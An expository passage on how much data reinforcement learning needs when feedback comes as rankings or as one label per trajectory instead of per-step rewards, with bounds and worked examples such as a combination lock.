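People can also give more than one bit at a time by ranking several trajectories. A ranking of eight can carry up to 15 bits. Wang and colleagues consider rankings of K trajectories under the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry. The person picks the first trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward, then picks each later one from those remaining in the same way.

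To use this in their interface, Wang and colleagues fill the list with K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ₀. Under the model, each list yields K/2 independent comparisons. This reduces the number of queries by a factor of order K, until one query supplies all m comparisons. They doubt that a real person would rank identical copies independently. The workload also falls by less than the number of queries, because ranking a long list takes more effort than choosing between two items.

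### One label per trajectory

The cost of receiving one label per trajectory can be anything from negligible to exponential, and it also affects learners that observe numeric rewards. For learning from a fixed dataset, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that it costs one extra factor of H. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, their algorithm needs a number of trajectories of order

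H⁴ · C / ε²,

where C is the largest factor by which the best policy can visit a state and action more often than the data do. A matching lower bound of order H⁴/ε² holds even if C is at most 2 and transitions are deterministic.

Ren and Xie extend the algorithm to preferences and keep the same dependence on H, apart from constants of the preference model. However, these constants can also grow with H. For total rewards up to H, the curvature constant is about e^H, which soon exceeds H⁴ as H increases.

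The extra factor can disappear in small tasks where the learner collects its own data. In *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues obtain regret of order √(SAH³K) over K episodes when K is large. The average regret per episode then falls to ε after about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same order that Wang and colleagues quote for UCBVI-BF, which observes the reward at every step.

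Noise may explain part of the difference from the offline result. The sum of H independent rewards between 0 and 1 has variance at most H/4. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and H with the right average, whose variance can be as high as H²/4.

Chen, Jia and colleagues also find that learning from totals is only slightly harder when coverability is bounded, since their algorithm needs at most about H times as many runs as a comparable one for per-step rewards. Without that condition, they prove that the gap can be exponential, using tasks with two steps, known transitions and generalized linear rewards in d dimensions. About d²/ε² runs are enough to come within ε of the best policy when the learner sees a reward at each step, but any learner that sees only the total needs a number of runs exponential in d to come within 0.1.

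A simple task illustrates how this can happen. The learner chooses a unit vector a, and the rewards depend on its overlap z = ⟨θ, a⟩ with an unknown unit vector θ. The two steps pay

¼(1 + z) + ½ · max(0, z − ½) and ¼(1 − z).

The second reward is linear in θ, so a learner that observes it can estimate θ from a moderate number of runs. But the linear parts cancel in the total reward, which is ½ + ½ · max(0, z − ½). This equals ½ for every choice whose overlap with θ is at most ½, and in 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 260,000 has a larger overlap. Almost every comparison of two runs is therefore an exact tie, which makes learning from preferences hard. The link function does not cause this difficulty, since the reward differences never exceed ¼.

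Kausik and colleagues give another example, a combination lock with H digits and A options for each. If the learner hears a click after each correct digit, it can find the combination one digit at a time. If feedback comes only at the end, it has to search among A^H combinations, and the regret of any algorithm is at least of order √(A^H · T). With six digits and ten options for each, there are a million combinations, but a learner that hears the clicks has to test at most 60 options.

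Even good data for every step may not help if the goal is for all steps to succeed. Ren and Xie prove that a learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2^H trajectories for this goal, where H is the number of steps. When the data come from random choices between two actions, each step is correct half the time, but all H steps are correct in only one of 2^H trajectories on average, or about one in a million for H = 20. Labels for single steps would reveal the correct actions after a few trajectories, so the learner doesn't need this many wherever people can judge partial progress.
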